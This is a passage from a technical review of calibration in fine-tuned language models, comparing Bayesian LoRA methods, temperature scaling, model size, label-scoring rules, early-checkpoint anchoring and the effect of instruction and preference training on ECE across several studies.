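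*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) also uses a variational last layer. At test time, its method, PoLAR-VBLL, samples only the last layer's weights and keeps the rest of the network fixed. It also replaces ordinary LoRA with a version that keeps the columns of its outer matrices perpendicular. Xiang and colleagues argue that ordinary LoRA tends to squeeze different texts into a narrow range of features, which would prevent the last layer from distinguishing familiar texts from unfamiliar ones. A Laplace step then refines the spread of the last layer's weights.

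They trained Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA with each method. In the table, C-LoRA is a method that computes the noise from the input text:

| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, ARC-Easy | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry ECE | Chemistry log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.3 | 10.3 | 48.0% | 28.7 | 1.75 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.4 | 5.1 | 48.0% | 11.7 | 1.19 |
| BLoB | 5.3 | 5.1 | 45.7% | 13.2 | 1.18 |
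| TFB | 6.2 | 4.0 | 46.9% | 17.8 | 1.23 |
| C-LoRA | 5.3 | 10.4 | 47.7% | 28.0 | 1.69 |
| PoLAR-VBLL before the Laplace step | 3.0 | 4.1 | 49.3% | 15.1 | 1.21 |

With the Laplace step, PoLAR-VBLL had the lowest chemistry ECE, 10.3, and the lowest log loss, 1.16. The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the methods, since BLoB's accuracy varied by 4.5 points between runs. C-LoRA matched BLoB in-domain but barely improved on plain LoRA in chemistry, so in-domain calibration again didn't predict calibration under shift.

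A classifier would have a log loss of 1.26 on the chemistry questions if it always gave its chosen answer 48% confidence, split the remaining probability equally among the other answers, and was right 48% of the time. Most of the Bayesian methods had a slightly lower loss, so their confidences carry some information about which answers are right. Plain LoRA had a higher loss than it would have had by giving every answer equal probability.

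These results also qualify Xiao and colleagues' finding that variational last layers are harmful. With the same perpendicular version of LoRA, the chemistry ECE was 15.1 with a variational last layer and 26.3 with an ordinary one. Xiao and colleagues had suggested that variational layers can't capture uncertainty well if developers add them only for fine-tuning, but Xiang and colleagues also added theirs only for fine-tuning. The two studies use different models and train the layer differently, so it's unclear which difference matters.

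### Bayesian methods against a single temperature

Xiang and colleagues don't compare their method with temperature scaling in these results. Samplawski and colleagues do, using the same kind of shift. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on OpenBookQA and tested them on five MMLU subjects. These are averages over the subjects for the three smallest models:

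| Method | ECE, 0.6B model | ECE, 1.7B | ECE, 4B | Log loss, 0.6B | Log loss, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 30.6 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Temperature scaling | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.6 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Test-time dropout, ten passes | 29.4 | 22.3 | 25.1 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| Ensemble of ten | 26.0 | 23.3 | 23.2 | 1.55 | 1.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 22.2 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 1.46 | 1.23 |
| TFB | 21.2 | 15.8 | 18.7 | 1.43 | 1.24 |
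| BLoB | 13.7 | 16.7 | 14.8 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| ScalaBL | 14.8 | 14.3 | 11.6 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

Temperature scaling, with one temperature fitted on OpenBookQA, does about as well as the best Bayesian methods and much better than ten-member ensembles. Accuracy doesn't change this conclusion, because the methods' average accuracies are within 4 points of one another at each of these three sizes. Each subject has at most about 100 questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 10 points with the 15 bins used here. The lowest ECEs in the table are therefore close to the smallest this test could show, and log loss is a better measure of the remaining differences. ScalaBL's log loss is only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than that of temperature scaling. The same research group produced ScalaBL and the benchmark, and when Xiang and colleagues tried to reproduce ScalaBL, they got low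 ECE but much lower accuracy.

Temperature scaling probably transfers well here because these three plain models were already 7 to 21 points overconfident on OpenBookQA, so the in-domain fit had an error to correct, as it did for BERT-medium. A Bayesian method might have a clearer advantage for a model that is already well calibrated in-domain, like ALBERT.

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on training sets of 160 to 10,234 examples from Winogrande, a test of which noun fills a blank. With few examples, the Bayesian methods gave better in-domain probabilities than plain LoRA, but the gap closed as the training set grew. They conclude that a developer who mainly wants calibrated probabilities will probably find it simpler to collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

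Disagreement between random draws can also help choose which examples to label next. On a task of matching formulas to graphs, Samplawski and colleagues repeatedly trained a model, chose ten more examples and added their labels. All the sampling methods reached a lower log loss than plain LoRA, and ScalaBL did especially well. But each method chose the examples and also made the final predictions, so the advantage may come from better probabilities on small training sets rather than better choices of examples.

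### What the methods cost

Most of these methods run the whole network once for every random draw, so ten draws take roughly ten times as long as one prediction. Peak memory hardly rises, because the draws run one after another. Laplace-LoRA needs far more memory than the others, and Samplawski and colleagues found that the gap widens with model size. PoLAR-VBLL runs the large network only once per text. On one test set, Xiang and colleagues measured 12 seconds for PoLAR-VBLL and 80 to 90 seconds for methods based on BLoB. PoLAR-VBLL used about 18 gigabytes of memory, while full Laplace approximations used about 41.

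An ensemble can still require less compute. In an in-domain test on SST-2 film reviews, *LoRA-Ensemble* reports predictions more than ten times as fast as Laplace-LoRA's, with better accuracy, log loss and Brier score and only slightly higher ECE. The method in *Bayesian-LoRA* needs about 1.2 times the training time of plain LoRA and some 420,000 extra parameters. The paper reports a best-case ECE reduction of 84%, which is not a typical gain on a new source.

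## Model size and fine-tuned large language models

Ensembles and Bayesian methods use extra computation on a model of a given size. A developer could instead use that computation on a larger model, which will usually be more accurate. Higher accuracy reduces overconfidence if confidence stays the same. It is harder to determine whether a larger model's confidence also adjusts better to unfamiliar text.

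### Small and large versions of BERT

Dan and Roth tried to isolate the effect of model size. Five of their six models are BERT models with the same design and pretraining data but different numbers of layers and vector lengths. BERT-tiny has 4 million parameters and BERT-base has 110 million. The sixth, ALBERT, has the same number of layers and vector length as BERT-base but only 12 million parameters, because its layers share weights. They fine-tuned each model for two to four passes over the training data and averaged the results over five runs.

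Model size had no consistent effect on in-domain calibration. Across six datasets, including film reviews and a grammaticality test, the average ECE was 3.7 points for BERT-tiny, 4.5 for BERT-base and between 4.6 and 5.4 for the three sizes in between. ALBERT had the lowest average, at 3.0.

The small models did much worse when Dan and Roth trained them on SNLI and tested them on MNLI. The last two columns give the change from SNLI to MNLI in points:

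| Model | Layers, vector length | MNLI accuracy | MNLI ECE | Fall in accuracy | Implied fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2, 128 | 47.7% | 19.64 | 34.3 | 17.3 |
| BERT-mini | 4, 256 | 56.6% | 15.61 | 30.1 | 18.1 |
| BERT-small | 4, 512 | 57.6% | 14.55 | 29.6 | 18.7 |
| BERT-medium | 8, 512 | 63.1% | 15.43 | 25.6 | 14.6 |
| ALBERT | 12, 768 | 67.1% | 8.36 | 22.0 | 14.5 |
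| BERT-base | 12, 768 | 69.9% | 7.25 | 19.4 | 14.9 |

Dan and Roth don't report mean confidence, so the last column is based on the assumption that the models were overconfident in every bin on both datasets. This is plausible because the temperatures fitted on SNLI reduced calibration error on MNLI for all six models, which suggests that those temperatures lowered confidence.

On this estimate, every model's confidence fell by 14 to 19 points, and BERT-base's fell slightly less than BERT-tiny's. The larger model was better calibrated because it lost less accuracy, so its confidence didn't need to fall as far to match.

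Low accuracy doesn't cause bad calibration by itself. BERT-tiny trained on MNLI has 69.7% accuracy on MNLI, almost the same as BERT-base trained on SNLI, but its ECE is only 3.61 points. The shift from Quora to Twitter also fits this account, since model size hardly changes accuracy or calibration there. All six models have accuracies between 85.9% and 87.4% and ECEs between 7.6 and 10.0 points.

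### Base and large encoders

Xiao and colleagues compared the base versions of their five encoders (109 to 140 million parameters) with the large versions (335 to 350 million). The large versions usually had slightly higher ECE in-domain and lower ECE on new sources. They also made fewer mistakes in both settings, so Xiao and colleagues recommend the larger version to anyone with the resources to use it.

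Commonsense reasoning was an exception, because the large versions were much better calibrated on it even in-domain. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are more aware of their uncertainty when they reason. A simpler explanation is that the larger models gain more accuracy on this task, which leaves them less overconfident. In the separate studies described earlier, BERT-base scored 79.4% on SWAG and BERT-large 86.7%, whereas on MNLI the two differed by only 1.5 points.

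The paper also reports that models with more errors on new sources tended to have higher ECE there. This correlation would appear even if every model had the same confidence, so it can't show that the larger models judge their own answers better. Much of this correlation may also come from HellaSWAG, where accuracy is lowest. The paper plots these results without giving mean confidence, so the contributions of accuracy and confidence to ECE can't be separated as they can in the BERT table.

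### Comparing models at equal accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to remove the effect of accuracy when comparing the calibration of larger and smaller models. One method reweights the larger model's answers until its accuracy matches the smaller model's.

Suppose a small model and a large one both give 90% confidence to their right answers and 80% to their wrong ones, but the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one 80%. Their mean confidences are 86% and 88%, so the small model is overconfident by 26 points and the large one by 8. We can match the large model's accuracy to the small model's by giving each of its right answers a weight of 60/80, or 0.75, and each wrong answer a weight of 40/20, or 2. After weighting, the large model has an accuracy of 60% and a mean confidence of 86%, so it is as overconfident as the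 small one.

They applied this to pairs of models from three families, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Depending on the method, controlling for accuracy reversed the ranking of the small and large model in up to 53% of comparisons. The models weren't fine-tuned on the tasks. Their confidence was either a figure in the model's output, the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true, or the agreement among repeated answers, rather than a probability over a fixed list of labels.

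*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used a stricter control, keeping only the exam questions that three models of different sizes all got right or all got wrong, so each model's accuracy was 54.3%. The Brier score worsened with model size. But this selection removes the questions that only the larger models could answer and leaves mostly very easy and very hard ones, as the paper acknowledges.

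*BAS* (2026) reports the more familiar result that larger models tend to have both higher accuracy and more reliable confidence. Its evidence includes ECE and the area under the risk-coverage curve, both of which depend on accuracy. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only a mild improvement with size, and the trend was inconsistent across models and ways of measuring confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the models' median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size, and calibration improved because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence.

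A developer choosing a model should still compare raw ECE, because users will receive the larger model's answers at its actual accuracy. The controlled comparisons matter for predicting calibration on harder text. If a model's ECE is low because its accuracy is high, it will lose that advantage wherever its accuracy falls.

### Reading label probabilities from a generative model

An encoder with a classification layer produces one logit per label. A generative language model instead gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the developer has to extract the label probabilities from these. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method is to assign a letter to each option, end the prompt where the answer should begin, and apply the softmax to the logits of the option letters alone.

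If a label is a word or phrase of several tokens, the developer can score its whole text. For a label ℓ with tokens *w*₁ to *w*<sub>T</sub>, the score is

$$s(\ell) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

and a softmax over the scores gives the label probabilities. Some developers divide each score by the number of tokens, so that long labels aren't at a disadvantage.

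That choice can decide which model looks better calibrated, as Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, found. They gave two versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, a few examples and had them sort sentences from medical abstracts into five types, such as "methods" and "results". Neither model was fine-tuned on the task. The ranges cover two prompts and three levels of numerical precision:

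| Model | ECE with summed scores | ECE with mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral, with extra training on medical articles | 6.3 to 11.7 | 25.3 to 32.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct, trained to follow instructions | 19.6 to 27.0 | 2.2 to 17.2 |

Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points. The reversal makes sense because taking the mean works much like temperature scaling. If every label had four tokens, dividing the scores by four would be identical to setting *T* = 4. The labels have three to five tokens, so mean scores greatly lower confidence, which improves the calibration of an overconfident model but makes a reasonably calibrated one underconfident. Fitting a separate temperature for each scoring rule would probably remove most of the difference, but Rasmussen and Qin fitted temperatures only for summed scores.

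### Fine-tuned models with billions of parameters

Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, fine-tuned three sizes of Llama-2 on SNLI and QQP. They used LoRA on models whose frozen weights they had compressed to four bits each. All these results are in-domain:

| Parameters | SNLI accuracy | SNLI mean confidence | SNLI ECE | SNLI Brier score | QQP ECE |
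|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 85.5% | 84.9% | 1.3 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| 13 billion | 88.3% | 83.2% | 5.5 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 70 billion | 91.1% | 80.2% | 11.0 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, has the lowest ECE on QQP but the highest on SNLI, where it is underconfident by 11 points. It still has the best Brier score on SNLI because its higher accuracy outweighs its calibration error. Its underconfidence on SNLI might help it on a new source, as it does for models trained with label smoothing, but Rai and colleagues didn't test this.

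The smaller models may not have been trained as well as they could have been. The 7-billion-parameter model is almost 4 points less accurate on SNLI than Dan and Roth's BERT-base, which has about a sixtieth of the parameters. The effect of size on in-domain ECE also varies between studies of the same models. Rai and colleagues found that BERT-tiny's ECE on QQP was 66% lower than BERT-base's, but Dan and Roth found that it was twice as high.

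The evidence under domain shift also shows no steady improvement in calibration with model size. When Samplawski and colleagues tested plain LoRA on new exam subjects, calibration error fell from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters but rose slightly at 4 billion.

Xie and colleagues show how little a large model's confidence may respond to a new source. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and read its probabilities from the option letters. They then tested it on harder questions from the same exams (ARC-Challenge), on another set of science questions (SciQ) and on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). The implied confidence again assumes overconfidence in every bin:

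| Test data | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (in-domain) | 92.8% | 6.5 | 99.4% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7 | 99.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3 | 98.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4 | 97.5% |

The fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy falls by 21 points from ARC-Easy to CommonsenseQA, but its confidence falls by only 2 points. By the same kind of estimate, BERT-base's confidence fell by 15 points from SNLI to MNLI, while its accuracy fell by 19. The Llama model's ECE is about nine-tenths of its error rate on every test set, so its ECE is low on SciQ only because it answers most of those questions correctly.

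### Early checkpoints as anchors

Much of this overconfidence develops late in fine-tuning. In one of Xie and colleagues' runs on SciQ, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early step and a late one, while its ECE rose from 2.8 points to 6.3. Stopping early would give up some accuracy, so they use the early model as a reference for further training:

1. Save a copy of the model early in fine-tuning. For language models, they use the pretrained model itself or a copy made after 5 to 15 training steps.
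2. Record the copy's probabilities for each training example.
3. Average the copy's feature vectors for each label, giving more weight to examples where it assigns a high probability to the correct label. Convert each example's similarity to these averages into a second set of probabilities.
4. Train the model with cross-entropy plus two penalties, one for departing from each set of probabilities.

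Unlike an encoder with a new, untrained classification layer, a generative model can answer with an option letter before any fine-tuning, so the original model can serve as a reference for its fine-tuned version.

| Test data | ECE, ordinary | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, early anchor | Accuracy, ordinary → anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 6.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 92.4% → 92.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 79.8% → 77.6% |
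| CommonsenseQA | 25.4 | 21.8 | 12.5 | 72.1% → 73.1% |

The anchor cuts the error by about half on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, and by more than half on SciQ. It also makes confidence respond more to the shift, with implied mean confidence of about 94% on ARC-Easy and 86% on CommonsenseQA.

The timing of the copy explains only part of the gain. In an in-domain test on ARC-Challenge, ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of 17.2 points, an anchor from late in training reduced it to 9.7, and an early anchor reduced it to 3.6. The late anchor was overconfident but still produced more than half of the early anchor's improvement, probably because any soft target limits the growth of the logits.

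Xie and colleagues' comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which is a serious omission. The ordinary model was already 6.5 points overconfident on ARC-Easy, so there was overconfidence for an in-domain temperature to correct. In Samplawski and colleagues' tests, a single temperature did about as well as the best Bayesian versions of LoRA.

### What instruction training does to label probabilities

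Most of the large models that developers use have had further training since pretraining. Developers typically train a model first on example answers to instructions and then on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, measured ECE on medical exam questions for versions of Llama-3.1-8B released after different stages:

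| Training after pretraining | ECE | ECE after their correction |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| The same, then preferences | 25.1 | 5.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 25.2 | 6.0 |

The closely related Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 9.5 points on these questions after pretraining alone. Preference training adds the most calibration error. It rewards the model for widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers but doesn't require the probabilities to match how often answers are right.

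Prompt format can also worsen calibration. Rasmussen and Qin cite a 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, which found that the templates chat models use to mark conversation turns have this effect independently of the training.

Luo and colleagues' correction uses the pretrained model's confidence in place of labels. They run the pretrained and instruction-trained models on unlabelled questions, keep only the questions where both give the same answer, and find the temperature that brings the instruction-trained model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's.

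A two-option example shows why the method discards questions on which the two models disagree. Suppose the pretrained model always assigns 80% probability to its answer and is right 80% of the time. The instruction-trained model is right 84% of the time and chooses the same answer on four questions out of five. Its two logits always differ by 3, so its confidence is 95.3%. Matching the pretrained model on the shared answers alone gives a temperature *T* of 2.16 and a confidence of 80%, which is 4 points below the instruction-trained model's accuracy. On the other questions, the pretrained model assigns only 20% to the answer that the instruction-trained model chose. Including those questions lowers the average confidence to match to 68% and raises *T* to 3.98, which leaves the instruction-trained model underconfident by 16 points.

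When the pretrained model and the other model disagree on an example with two options, no finite temperature is best for that example alone, because confidence can't go below 50%. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, but it doesn't always hold with three or more, because a finite temperature can be best if the pretrained model favours the other model's close second choice.

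Across 57 exam subjects, the method cut the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 points to 8.6. Temperature scaling with labels reached 9.7, though it had only a small validation set for each subject. The reference model can come from another developer. With the pretrained Gemma-3-12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on the medical questions fell from 21.2 to 7.0.

This approach could suit domain shift, because a developer can fit the temperature on unlabelled text from the new source. But Afrin and Shihab's proof that unlabelled text alone can't guarantee calibration still applies. The approach relies on the pretrained model being calibrated on the new source, and if that model is overconfident there, it will pass on its error. Luo and colleagues tested general instruction-trained models, not classifiers fine-tuned on one source and moved to another.

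*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) does test a new source. It fine-tuned a preference-trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 questions from three datasets with an objective designed for calibration, then tested it on ARC-Challenge:

| Method | ECE in-domain | ECE on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model | 19.5 | 12.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Label smoothing | 19.0 | 10.1 |
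| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 2.4 | 6.9 |

The special fine-tuning was far better than temperature scaling in-domain but no better on the new source. The original model's ECE was lower on ARC-Challenge than in-domain because those questions were easier for it. It answered 78% of them correctly, compared with 62% in-domain.

### Large models and encoders on the same texts

None of these studies fine-tunes a large generative model and an encoder on the same source and tests both on another. Piccolo and colleagues come closest, but their large models were not trained on the emotion datasets. Their decision models had at most about half the calibration error of encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset.

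Higher accuracy may explain much of that gap. The three best untrained systems (two decision models and the general language model GPT-6 Luna) scored 8 to 15 macro-F1 points higher than the transferred encoders, and the difference in ECE was about as large, at 10 to 14 points. This comparison is rough because macro-F1 and accuracy are different measures. Size alone doesn't explain the higher scores. A decision model with 2 billion parameters beat a general language model of the same size by 10 macro-F1 points, and Piccolo and colleagues attribute this advantage to the decision model's training.
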